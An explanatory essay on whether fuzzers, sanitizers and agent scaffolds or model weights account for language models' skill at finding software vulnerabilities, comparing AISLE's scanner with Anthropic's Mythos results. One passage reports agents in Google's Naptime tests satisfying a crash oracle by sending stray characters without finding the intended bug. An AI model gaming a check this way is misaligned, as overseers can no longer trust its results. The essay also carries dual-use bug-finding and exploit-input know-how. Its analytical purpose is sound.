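# Do fuzzers, sanitizers and agent scaffolds, or model weights, supply language models' ability to find vulnerabilities?

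## How fuzzers, sanitizers and language-model agents find bugs

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to crash the program, read private data or run their own code. Programmers have long looked for such mistakes with fuzzers, which are programs that run another program on very many generated inputs to find ones that crash it. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025 (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026, *CyberGym-E2E*).

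Since about 2023, people have also used large language models to look for bugs, but rarely without other tools. A typical system gives the model a fuzzer, a debugger and a sanitizer (checks that the compiler adds to a program to stop it and print a report when a particular kind of error occurs). The system also runs the model in a loop, so that it can try something, look at the result and try again. This raises the question of which part of the system is responsible when it finds a bug.

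It can be hard to separate a language model's contribution from a fuzzer's. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) announced 26 new vulnerabilities "found with AI". The model wrote fuzz targets, the small entry programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Its prompt asked for a target that compiled and called a given function, but did not ask it to look for flaws. A fuzzer then supplied the inputs. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and had probably been there for two decades. As far as Google could tell, the existing human-written fuzz targets could never have exposed it, so the discovery can reasonably be credited to the model as well as the fuzzer.

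One way to answer the question is to measure a component's marginal contribution, which is how many more bugs the system finds with it than without it, all else unchanged.

The answer affects how much AI developers can reduce misuse through data filtering, which means removing chosen material from a model's training data so that the model does not learn from it. A developer might filter out exploit code, write-ups of old vulnerabilities and other security material. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned, but it does not change fuzzers or sanitizers, which anyone can download. If the tools and the agent loop supply most of the ability to find bugs, filtering removes little of it. If the weights supply most of it, filtering might remove a lot, but only if the useful part of the weights comes from security texts rather than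 from ordinary code.

"Harness" has two meanings in this field. People who fuzz use it for the fuzz target. Google's prompt asks the model for a "fuzzing harness" in this sense, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count each project's harnesses the same way in *SoK*, their study of the AI Cyber Challenge (a US government contest for automatic bug-finding systems). People who build agents use it for the software around the model, as in Lair's (2026) "agentic harness" in *From AI Agents to RCE*. So "a better harness found the bug" could refer to a few lines of C or to the whole agent system. From here on, "fuzz target" refers to the first meaning and "scaffold" to the second, which covers everything around a model that makes it work as an agent, including prompts, tools, loop, memory and checks.

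### A toy parser with one bug

Suppose a program reads files in an invented format. Each file starts with a magic value, a fixed marker that identifies the format, here the four letters TOY1. Next come four bytes of checksum, a number that the program computes from the rest of the file in order to reject damaged copies. Then there is a two-byte length field, n, and after it the data. In slightly simplified C:

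```c
int parse(const uint8_t *in, size_t size) {
    if (size < 10)    return -1;
    if (in[0] != 'T') return -1;               // magic value
    if (in[1] != 'O') return -1;
    if (in[2] != 'Y') return -1;
    if (in[3] != '1') return -1;
    if (u32(in + 4) != crc32(in + 8, size - 8))
        return -1;                             // checksum
    size_t n = u16(in + 8);                    // length field
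    if (n > size - 10) return -1;              // does the file hold n bytes?
    uint8_t *buf = malloc(60);
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = in[10 + i];                   // no check of n against 60
    ...
}
```

The parser checks that the file holds n bytes of data, but never checks that n bytes fit in the 60-byte buffer it has reserved for them. A file with n = 100 makes it write 40 bytes past the end of the buffer. Lair gives nearly the same example of what makes a researcher suspicious when reading code: a length field that the program validates in one place but not in another.

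Someone has to write a fuzz target before the fuzzer can run. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for the fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, describes the target as a function that accepts an array of bytes and does something interesting with them. The function must handle any input, including empty, huge or malformed input, and must never exit. It should also be fast and behave the same way each time. For the toy parser, the function needs only one line, which calls `parse` on the bytes.

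Targets for real libraries are harder to write because the function being tested often needs some setup first. In one of Google's examples, the model's first target crashed immediately because it tried to open data in a database table that did not exist. The model identified the cause from the failure and added a statement that creates the table. In one project, model-written targets raised coverage from 77 lines of code to 5,434. In another, cJSON, a new target exposed a vulnerability in a function that a human-written target already exercised. This can happen because two targets can call the same function with different settings and reach different states.

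### Guessing with and without feedback

The simplest fuzzer sends random bytes. Four random bytes spell TOY1 once in 2^32 tries, about 4.3 billion. At 10,000 runs a second (an assumed but reasonable speed for a small parser), the fuzzer needs five days on average to get past only the first four comparisons.

Coverage-guided fuzzing adds a memory of which inputs got somewhere. The compiler inserts extra instructions that record which parts of the code each run reaches, and the fuzzer repeats a simple cycle:

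1. Take an input from the queue.
2. Mutate it: flip some bits, add a small number to a byte, delete or insert a block, splice in part of another input.
3. Run the fuzz target on the result.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier run had reached, add the new input to the queue. Otherwise throw it away.

AFL, the fuzzer that made this approach popular, records edges, which are moves from one block of code to the next. It counts them in a 64-kilobyte table, according to AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, an old description of the original design. The counts are deliberately coarse, so AFL treats a block running twice instead of once as new behaviour but ignores a loop running 48 times instead of 47.

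In the toy parser example, the fuzzer starts from a file of zeros. Eventually a mutation sets the first byte to T, and the parser gets one comparison further than before. That counts as new code, so the fuzzer keeps the file and mutates it further. It now needs only the O to reach the next comparison. Each byte takes about 256 random tries, so all four take about 4 × 256 = 1,024 if the mutations hit the right position. If they can land anywhere in a 100-byte file, the total is a hundred times larger, about 100,000 tries, which takes ten seconds instead of five days.

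The LLVM manual shows this in practice with an even smaller example, a function that crashes on the three characters "HI!". Guessing three bytes blindly would take some 17 million tries, but in the manual's log, the last progress line before the crash is for run 1,832.

*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes how AFL, which had no features specific to images, generated a valid JPEG. The program under test expected a JPEG, but the only starting input was a text file with the word "hello". Within about a millisecond, AFL found that 0xff as the first byte changed the path through the code, although the error message stayed essentially the same. It then found 0xd8 as the second byte, which completed the opening marker of a JPEG. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL's queue held a valid image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

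AFL++'s documentation includes a test of how much feedback helps a fuzzer. The target was GNU patch, a small utility that applies changes to text files. Blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code, while AFL's feedback-guided method reached 1,765, nearly eight times as many, with a comparable number of runs. This is only one old test on one program.

The starting inputs, called the seed corpus, also matter. If the fuzzer starts with one valid TOY1 file, the magic value is no longer a problem, because most mutations leave those four bytes alone. The LLVM manual recommends a varied set of valid and invalid samples, such as small PNG, JPEG and GIF files for a graphics library, and warns that fuzzing without seeds is less efficient when the code expects complex, structured input.

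The fuzzer's progress depends on each correct byte reaching new code, which happens here because the toy parser compares the magic value one byte at a time. Many programs would compare all four bytes at once, as a single 32-bit number. Three correct bytes would then reach no more code than none, and the odds of guessing the value would return to one in 2^32. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) gives the example of a function that fails only when its input equals 0xbabdcafe, a value that a generic fuzzer has almost no chance of guessing. AFL's author acknowledged the same weakness in 2014 and expected AFL to have much less success creating PNG files.

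Fuzzer developers have since found ways around this roadblock. One is to have the compiler split a large comparison into single-byte steps, so that the fuzzer can detect when it has some of the bytes right. *WEIZZ* (2019) reviews this method and several alternatives. Another is to copy the expected value out of the running program. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) does this, relying on the fact that input bytes often appear unchanged, or nearly so, in the comparison. The fuzzer records both sides of each comparison. If the input starts with "abcd" and the program compares "abcd" with "TOY1", the fuzzer puts "TOY1" where "abcd" was and runs the program again. A comparison that would take billions of guesses to get past then takes a handful of runs. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) describes AFL++'s version of this technique, and libFuzzer by default also uses the values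 in comparisons to guide its mutations. Recent fuzzers therefore do much more than try random inputs.

### Why the checksum is worse

After checking the magic value, the parser computes a checksum over everything from byte 8 onwards and compares it with the one stored in the file. The fuzzer has to change the length field to reach the bug, but this changes the correct checksum, so the parser rejects the file unless the same mutation also updates the stored checksum to match. That happens by luck about once in 2^32 tries. Coverage feedback doesn't help, because the parser rejects every file with a wrong checksum at the same line.

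Copying the compared value into the file gives the fuzzer one valid file, but the next mutation of the data makes that file invalid again.

Fuzzers can get past obstacles such as checksums with help from a person or from extra machinery in the fuzzer. The LLVM manual suggests compiling a special version of the program for fuzzing with such obstacles switched off, and gives the PNG format, which has a checksum on every chunk, as a typical case. This takes a person who knows that the check is there. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes TaintScope, which automates the process. It locates the checksum test, patches it out and fuzzes the patched program. When a file crashes the patched program, TaintScope computes the correct checksum for that file so that it crashes the original program too. REDQUEEN also patches out the check and repairs the inputs afterwards.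 It can handle nested checksums and needs no source code. Aschermann and colleagues used it to find 65 new bugs in real programs and operating-system drivers.

A checksum stops an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer, but a specialised fuzzer may get past it without a language model. A comparison between systems with and without a model will therefore overstate the model's contribution if the system without one uses a weak fuzzer.

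### How a sanitizer notices the overflow

If a file with n = 100 does get through, the parser writes 40 bytes past the end of its buffer. The program may well carry on with slightly damaged memory and exit normally. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would then miss the overflow.

AddressSanitizer, a popular sanitizer for C and C++, makes the program stop at that point. In 2012 Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, described how it works. It reserves one eighth of the program's address space as shadow memory, in which one shadow byte records the state of eight bytes of ordinary memory:

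- 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes.
- A number k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k.
- A negative number means that it may use none of them. Different negative numbers stand for different reasons, for example that the program has already freed this memory.

AddressSanitizer also replaces `malloc`, the function that allocates memory, with a version that leaves a gap, called a redzone, on each side of every buffer. It poisons each redzone by writing negative numbers into the redzone's shadow bytes. In the 2012 design, redzones on the heap, the memory that `malloc` manages, were at least 32 bytes long.

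The toy parser's 60-byte buffer fills seven groups of eight bytes and half of an eighth group. Its shadow bytes are therefore 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 4, with negative numbers before and after. The compiler puts a small check in front of every read and write in the program. For a write of one byte to address Addr, the check does this:

```
k = shadow byte at (Addr >> 3) + Offset
if k != 0 and (Addr & 7) + 1 > k: report the error and stop
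```

Shifting the address right by three divides it by eight to find the shadow byte, and `Addr & 7` gives the position within the group of eight. Counting from zero, the last byte the parser's loop can safely write is byte 59, at position 3 in the last group. The write goes ahead because 3 + 1 = 4 is not greater than the shadow byte's value of 4. Byte 60 is at position 4, and 4 + 1 = 5 is greater than 4, so the program stops at the first byte past the end of the buffer. It then prints the kind of error, the line that caused it and where the buffer came from.

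When a program frees memory, AddressSanitizer also poisons the whole region and keeps it in a quarantine queue for a while. If the program uses the memory during that time, AddressSanitizer's check finds a poisoned shadow byte.

AddressSanitizer still misses some errors. A write that skips over the redzone may land in another live buffer, where the shadow byte is 0, so the check passes. The toy parser can't do this because it writes bytes in sequence and must cross the redzone, but a parser that wrote a single byte at position n could. The checks also slow the program, by 73% on average in the original measurements and by a factor of about two according to LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*. False alarms are very rare. The manual lists one exception, a check on containers such as C++ vectors, and otherwise advises users to recheck apparent false positives.

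That reliability makes a sanitizer report a good oracle, which is a test of whether an input has really triggered a bug. An input that passes this test is a proof of vulnerability. A sanitizer detects only the errors it checks for, so AddressSanitizer does not report a missing password check.

### Sorting the crashes

Once a fuzzer reaches the toy bug, it will produce many crashing files, with n = 61, n = 75, n = 90 and so on. Crash triage means reproducing the crashes, merging duplicates and judging which ones are security flaws.

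Merging crashes that come from the same bug is difficult because two unrelated bugs can crash at the same address inside a shared library function, and a single bug can crash with many different call histories. According to AFL++, AFL counts a crash as new if its run includes an edge that no earlier crash had, or lacks an edge that all earlier crashes had. The toy crashes all follow the same edges, so they count as one.

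The next step is usually to shrink the crashing file until a person can see what matters in it. AFL's tool for this deletes or overwrites parts of the file and keeps each change if the program still crashes. It can't shrink a file in the toy format, because every deletion breaks the checksum and the program then rejects the file instead of crashing. Anyone who wants a smaller file has to know how to recompute the checksum.

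Judging the crash comes last, and a correct sanitizer report can still mislead at this step. In an example from Google, AddressSanitizer caught a read of freed memory in the code of Snappy, a compression library. The mistake was in the fuzz target, which had freed the memory before Snappy was done with it. A language model given the report and the relevant source code correctly traced the mistake to the fuzz target. In 2024, Google was not yet confident enough in such judgements to do without human review.

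### What the model does differently

An agent loop is a cycle in which a model chooses an action, a tool carries it out and the model reads the result. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published an early example under the name Naptime. Their scaffold gave the model four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source of any function and the places that refer to it
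- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for building input files
- a debugger, which can pause the program at a chosen line and show the values there, with the program compiled under AddressSanitizer
- a reporter, with which the model declares success or gives up

When the model reported success, a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed. Each attempt in the main tests had at most 16 steps. The model got several independent attempts at each problem, because Glazunov and Brand had found that pursuing several ideas within one attempt was very inefficient.

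Given the toy parser, such an agent might first ask for the source of `parse`. It reads that the file must begin with TOY1, that the next four bytes are a checksum of the rest, and that nothing limits n to 60. The five days of blind guessing, and the thousand tries with feedback, shrink to reading one line. The model then writes a script:

```python
import struct, zlib

data = b"A" * 100                              # 100 bytes for a 60-byte buffer
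body = struct.pack("<H", len(data)) + data     # length field, then data
checksum = struct.pack("<I", zlib.crc32(body))

open("crash.toy", "wb").write(b"TOY1" + checksum + body)
```

The script produces a valid file, the parser accepts it, and AddressSanitizer stops the program at byte 60. To make the file smaller, the model can change 100 to 61 and rerun the script, which recalculates the checksum.

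The script may fail the first time, for example because the model wrote the checksum's bytes in the wrong order. The parser only returns -1, from which the model can learn very little. With the debugger, the model can stop at the checksum comparison, see that one number is the other with its bytes reversed, fix the script and try again. An earlier benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, gave models no tools and no second try. They saw the whole source file and had to reply with a single string that would crash the program, without writing out any reasoning.

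Having the model write a script that generates the file, rather than the file itself, seems to be the natural solution. Python can easily compute a checksum over 102 bytes, a calculation that is very error-prone for a model working it out in text. Zhang and colleagues report that six of the seven finalist teams in the AI Cyber Challenge used models to produce seed inputs for fuzzers, and all six had the models write Python scripts to generate them.

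That arrangement also shows that models and fuzzers can work together. A file that a model writes can fail to crash the program but still be valid, which makes it a good seed for a fuzzer to vary in thousands of ways that the model would not try. The model can also use the fuzzer's coverage data to see where the fuzzer is stuck.

The agent depends on its oracle as much as the fuzzer does, and it can satisfy the oracle without finding the intended bug. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the benchmark's test programs contained a check that crashed the program on any character other than a digit or a letter from a to f, so an agent could "solve" the problem by sending almost any other character. When they removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

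The model, the Python interpreter and AddressSanitizer all helped find the bug in the toy parser. Without the model, an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer stops at the checksum and finds nothing. Without the interpreter, the model probably gets the checksum wrong. Without AddressSanitizer, the overflow may go unnoticed. A test that removes one part at a time could therefore credit each of the three with the whole bug, so marginal contributions do not have to add up to 100%.

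The model's contribution also depends on what else is in the system. If the parser is compiled with its checksum check disabled, or the fuzzer can patch checksums as REDQUEEN does, the fuzzer will most likely find the overflow by itself. The model's marginal contribution is then zero, even though neither the model nor the bug has changed. A figure for how much the weights contribute therefore means little without a description of the fuzzer, the build and the oracle on both sides of the comparison.

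## The view that the surrounding system supplies the capability

Some people who build bug-finding systems think that what surrounds the model matters more than which model it is. The best-known is Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose system finds and patches vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected organisations could use, and reported that it had found many bugs that were ten or twenty years old and one that was 27. Fort responded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", using "moat" to mean an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

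AISLE sells such a system. Its product page, *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*, offers the system for use with "the AI model of your choice", so the company benefits if customers believe that the choice of model matters little. In November 2026, Cohere, a Canadian model developer that competes with Anthropic, completed its purchase of AISLE, as Scott (2026) reported in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*.

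Lair, who works at the security company Quarkslab, largely agrees: "The edge isn't the AI model, but how you assemble the system around it." Lair's scaffold turns the target's code into a graph that agents can query, then takes the agents through fixed stages, and a human researcher checks the important steps. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, it found two vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine to run code on the user's machine.

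### Five tasks instead of one

Fort's argument starts by dividing the work into five tasks:

1. Scanning: going through a large codebase to decide which functions deserve a closer look.
2. Detection: seeing what is wrong with a piece of code, given the right piece.
3. Triage: separating real bugs from false alarms and judging how serious they are.
4. Patching: fixing the bug correctly.
5. Exploit construction: turning the bug into a working attack.

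Fort thinks that finding bugs, fixing them and constructing exploits need very different amounts of intelligence, and that a model can be good at one and poor at another. Fort concedes that constructing exploits may need a model like Mythos, and limits the claim to finding and fixing bugs.

For scanning and detection, Fort expects many adequate models searching everywhere to find more bugs than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. Small models are cheap enough to run on every file, and the surrounding system selects what the model sees, adds security knowledge to the prompts, rechecks the answers and discards false alarms. Fort also points out that Anthropic ran Mythos in a scaffold that ranked the files by how likely they were to contain bugs, ran the model on the most promising ones first, used AddressSanitizer as the oracle and then validated the results.

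Fort's argument about the "moat" doesn't show that the model contributes little. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort wrote that "the AI model does the heavy lifting" and that the system is where competitors differ. These claims can both be true. If every company can get an adequate model, their results will differ mainly because of their systems, even if none of them would find much without a model. So Fort could be right that replacing one adequate model with another changes little, even if removing the model altogether would greatly reduce what a system finds.

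### Eight models and two bugs

Fort's first evidence came from two of the bugs that Anthropic had presented. One was in the part of the FreeBSD operating system that lets computers share files over a network. A function rebuilds a message's header in a 128-byte buffer. It writes 32 bytes of fixed fields, then copies in credentials whose length the sender chooses, without checking that they fit in the remaining 96 bytes. This is almost the same mistake as in the toy parser, and it had been in FreeBSD for 17 years.

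Fort gave eight models this function on its own, told them that it handled credentials from the network and that the length came from the incoming packet, and asked them to assess any security vulnerabilities. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight identified the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token, and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

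The other bug, in the operating system OpenBSD, is much harder to see because a reader has to combine several facts. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge ranges of them. The numbers eventually wrap around to zero, so the code decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting them and looking at the sign. This works when the numbers are close together but fails when they are about 2^31 apart, much as a clock face can't show whether 12 comes before or after 6. OpenBSD also failed to check the start of an acknowledged range against the lowest valid number. An attacker can therefore choose a start that makes two contradictory comparisons both succeed. The code then deletes every entry in a list and tries to write to an entry that no longer exists.

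On this function the same eight models did very differently. Fort graded their answers:

| Model | Grade | Answer on the OpenBSD function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | Explained the whole chain and proposed the right fix |
| Kimi K2 | A- | Explained most of it |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | Saw the write to a missing entry, but not what leads to it |
| DeepSeek R1 | B- | Saw the same write, but dismissed the wraparound |
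| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | Saw fragments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | Saw none of the main steps |
| Codestral 2508 | D | Misread the comparisons |
| Qwen3 32B | F | Declared the code safe |

The best answer came from a model that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, far fewer than DeepSeek R1's 37 billion, which supports Fort's claim that size is a poor guide. But the table also shows that, when models received the same prompt and already isolated code, the choice of weights could determine whether the answer fully explained the bug or wrongly declared the code safe. Some prompts also contained hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior", which points to the least obvious part of the OpenBSD bug.

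In a third test, Fort gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't, because it discards the user's input. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, while GPT-OSS-120b and many larger commercial models got it wrong. Fort concludes that no model is consistently best at security work. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 later passed this test, so part of the pattern was due to how recent the models were.

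The security company Semgrep found similar unevenness in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. It tested 17 setups on one kind of web flaw, in which a program gives users records that they shouldn't be able to see. Mythos ranked 15th by the share of known bugs it found, below an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. But Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it in a product that was looking for many kinds of flaw at once.

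### Who does the searching?

The main objection to Fort's probes is that isolating the vulnerable function already does most of the searching for the model. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, and a model that recognises a bug in a few dozen isolated lines might never have noticed it in the full codebase. It might also report bugs in thousands of harmless functions. Most of Fort's models reported a bug even in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function.

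Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much isolating the vulnerable function helps. It gave five models a simple prompt to find the vulnerability, first with the whole file and then with only the function that contained it, and ran each test eight times. The three commercial models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) made the FreeBSD bug their main finding in 2 of 24 runs with the whole file and in all 24 with the function alone. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but only after reporting something else. It missed the OpenBSD bug in every whole-file run, but identified at least two of the bug's three parts in every run with the function alone.

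Even the whole-file test gives away most of the search. The FreeBSD file has 1,653 lines, about one line in 4,500 of the kernel.

Fort accepts that the probes give an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided scan. But he argues that a well-designed scaffold produces the same kind of narrowed context, so handing the model an isolated function only imitates what a real system does. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested with a scaffold that has no advance information about the vulnerability.

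Fort published one about a week later. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines of Python. It handles each file separately:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file: what it does, where outside input enters and which buffers have a fixed size.
2. A second call uses the briefing to look for bugs, with worked examples of common mistakes in the prompt.
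3. The model rechecks each finding over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for related lines. Another call then makes the final decision.

The scanner reads all the code instead of picking out promising functions, so the problem shifts from locating the right function to sorting a long list of findings. It has no agent loop and never runs the code.

Fort ran the scanner three times with each of six models on the file containing the FreeBSD bug, without telling them where in the file to look. GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5.4 found the bug every time, three other models found it twice, and Qwen3 32B found it once. Fort argues that the scanner would do equally well if it started from the whole directory, because it treats every file separately.

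Semgrep and Fort both tested GPT-5.4 on the FreeBSD bug. With Semgrep's simple prompt and the whole file, the model reported the bug as its main finding in two of eight runs. With Fort's scanner, it found the bug in all three runs. The scaffold probably explains much of this difference, but Semgrep counted only the model's main finding as a success, while Fort counted any finding that passed the checks. The comparison also rests on only eleven runs.

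So a scaffold can find the FreeBSD function without a pointer to it. However, the test wasn't blind, because Fort built the scanner after Anthropic had published the bug and tuned its prompts for memory errors in C, the class to which the bug belongs. Bugs that nobody knew about are better evidence. Fort ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. It produced hundreds of findings, and Fort used coding assistants and human judgement to review the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, so the small model didn't do all the work alone. FreeBSD's maintainer for network file sharing confirmed a bug in the same part of the code as Anthropic's. Another finding was a memory error about 26 years old, which Fort reproduced with AddressSanitizer. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model usage.

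An outside researcher, clearbluejar, then tried to repeat the FreeBSD result in *System Over Model, Tested*. The scanner read about 50 files, some 20,000 lines, with two open-weight models that run on one consumer graphics card. Neither model reported the bug the first time. Gemma 4 31B cited a length check that the code doesn't contain, and GPT-OSS-20b found the bug but rejected it when rechecking. These misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the vulnerable file, Gemma found the bug all 17 times, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the recheck in 11 of 14 tries.

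False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run ended with 30 supposedly valid findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the bug clearbluejar was looking for. Adding a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the flawed code cut the 30 to five. When given the true finding from another run, the stage kept it all five times. Changing the scaffold but not the weights made the output much more useful, as Fort's view predicts.

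No comparable result exists for the OpenBSD bug. Fort scanned that kernel too and reported several possible bugs, but didn't claim to have rediscovered the one from Anthropic's announcement. The scanner also couldn't match AISLE's full system. It reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier, and some were missed by every model that Fort tried.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD bug, but only Opus 4.6 reproduced the harder OpenBSD bug, which suggests that the choice of model mattered for the harder one.

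Running a model repeatedly helps only if it has some chance of finding the bug on each pass. If a model finds a bug in one pass out of three, and the passes are independent, five passes find it with probability 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. If the model can't follow the reasoning needed to find the bug, its chance is zero on every pass, and more passes add only false alarms. Cheap models in large numbers can therefore replace a strong one on bugs like FreeBSD's, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they can do so on bugs like OpenBSD's.

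### AISLE's full system against Mythos

AISLE's full system has a much stronger record than its small scanner. Of the eight security advisories FreeBSD published in April 2026, it credited three to Joshua Rogers of AISLE and two to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude". Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, counts three each by adding to Anthropic's total the file-sharing bug from its announcement, which FreeBSD had disclosed in March. AISLE found its three bugs after Anthropic had examined the same codebase, and one of them lets an attacker on the local network take full control of a machine.

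Fort gives similar counts for two other projects. In its April 2026 release, OpenSSL credited AISLE with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one. Anthropic's was also among AISLE's five, and AISLE had reported it 63 days earlier.

The other project is curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In August 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in the code and that OpenAI's Codex Security also had no findings on its list. AISLE then sent in 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days curl's security team had accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities. By October, AISLE had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that no other group or person had ever found as many.

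The projects' own maintainers decided which reports were real, so these results are hard to dismiss as marketing. They are good evidence that AISLE can compete with Mythos at finding bugs. The six-to-zero result in curl is less lopsided than it sounds, because it excludes whatever Mythos had already found there. AISLE had also examined the code before. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on Stenberg's blog daniel.haxx.se, lists AISLE among three AI tools that had together led to 200 to 300 bug fixes by May. Three bugs each in FreeBSD is a very small sample, and Fort acknowledges that either company may have findings that are not yet public.

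The comparison is much weaker as evidence about systems and models. AISLE and Anthropic used different scaffolds, different staff, unknown amounts of effort and probably different models, so we can't tell from the counts which difference mattered. Fort doesn't name the models behind the FreeBSD and curl results, and AISLE has used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's. Skilled staff also matter. Stenberg describes AISLE's findings as "backed up by a team of skilled humans", and Fort lists the expertise of the organisation that runs a system among the things that make it good.

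Fort also writes that AISLE can run on open models "fine-tuned and scaffolded with care by security professionals". Fine-tuning is extra training that changes a model's weights, so part of what Fort credits to the system may be security knowledge that AISLE has put into the model.

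## The view that the model's weights supply the capability

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on its own model, points to a different conclusion from Fort's. It describes a scaffold that contains almost no security knowledge and reports that the model still found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If the scaffold supplies so little, most of the skill must lie in the model's weights.

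Anthropic, like AISLE, sells the product it credits for the capability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), organisations with access to the model pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits run out.

### What surrounded Mythos Preview

The scaffold works like this:

1. The researchers start a container, an isolated environment without internet access, which holds the program and its source code.
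2. The model ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
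4. Each copy reads the code, looks for possible flaws and runs the program to test them, with a debugger if it wants one. AddressSanitizer confirms memory errors. The copy finishes by reporting either that it found no bug or how to trigger one.
5. A final copy of the model receives the bug report and has to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". This removes bugs that are genuine but too obscure to matter.

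Very little of this is specific to security. The prompt has no worked examples of common mistakes, unlike the one for Fort's scanner. The model also had to find the right function itself, whereas Fort supplied it in the first probes. In FreeBSD, Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours before reporting the file-sharing overflow, then wrote a working attack without human help.

The people running the model didn't need to supply security knowledge either. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine, left it overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

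An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, also found vulnerabilities with little support. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave it a virtual machine with ordinary utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them. The team found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and then read through the code, but neither worked. It then searched the project's change history and came across an old security fix. It looked for other places that called the same function without the fix and found one that was vulnerable.

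The Ghostscript example supports the weights view because the model had a fuzzer, got nothing from it and found the bug another way. But the model used the project's history as well as its weights, and that history showed what kind of mistake to look for and which function to check.

### Why five million tests missed a bug in FFmpeg

Anthropic's best published example is a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that browsers, phones and streaming services use to process video. People have fuzzed FFmpeg for years, and some have written research papers about how to fuzz libraries like it.

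The bug is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder must check whether a neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. It first fills the table with 65,535, which means "no slice here yet".

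The table's entries are 16 bits long, so they can hold numbers only up to 65,535, but the 32-bit counter that numbers the slices can go higher. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter normally stays far below 65,535. An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that one slice gets the number 65,535. That number matches the table entry for a position outside the picture, so the decoder treats a block that doesn't exist as a real neighbour and writes outside its buffer.

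Anthropic says automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. The line fails only for one extreme value, so running it with other values doesn't reveal the bug. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* illustrates this with a small web server. A fuzzer ran one of the server's functions 1,910 times and found nothing, although the function divides by zero whenever a user-controlled field equals 4,312.

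The fuzzing techniques described earlier don't help much here:

- A second slice may reach new code, but the 2,000th runs the same code as the 1,999th, so coverage feedback gives the fuzzer no reason to keep adding slices.
- The slice number comes from FFmpeg's own counter, so there are no bytes in the file for REDQUEEN to replace. The only way to raise the number is to add more slices.
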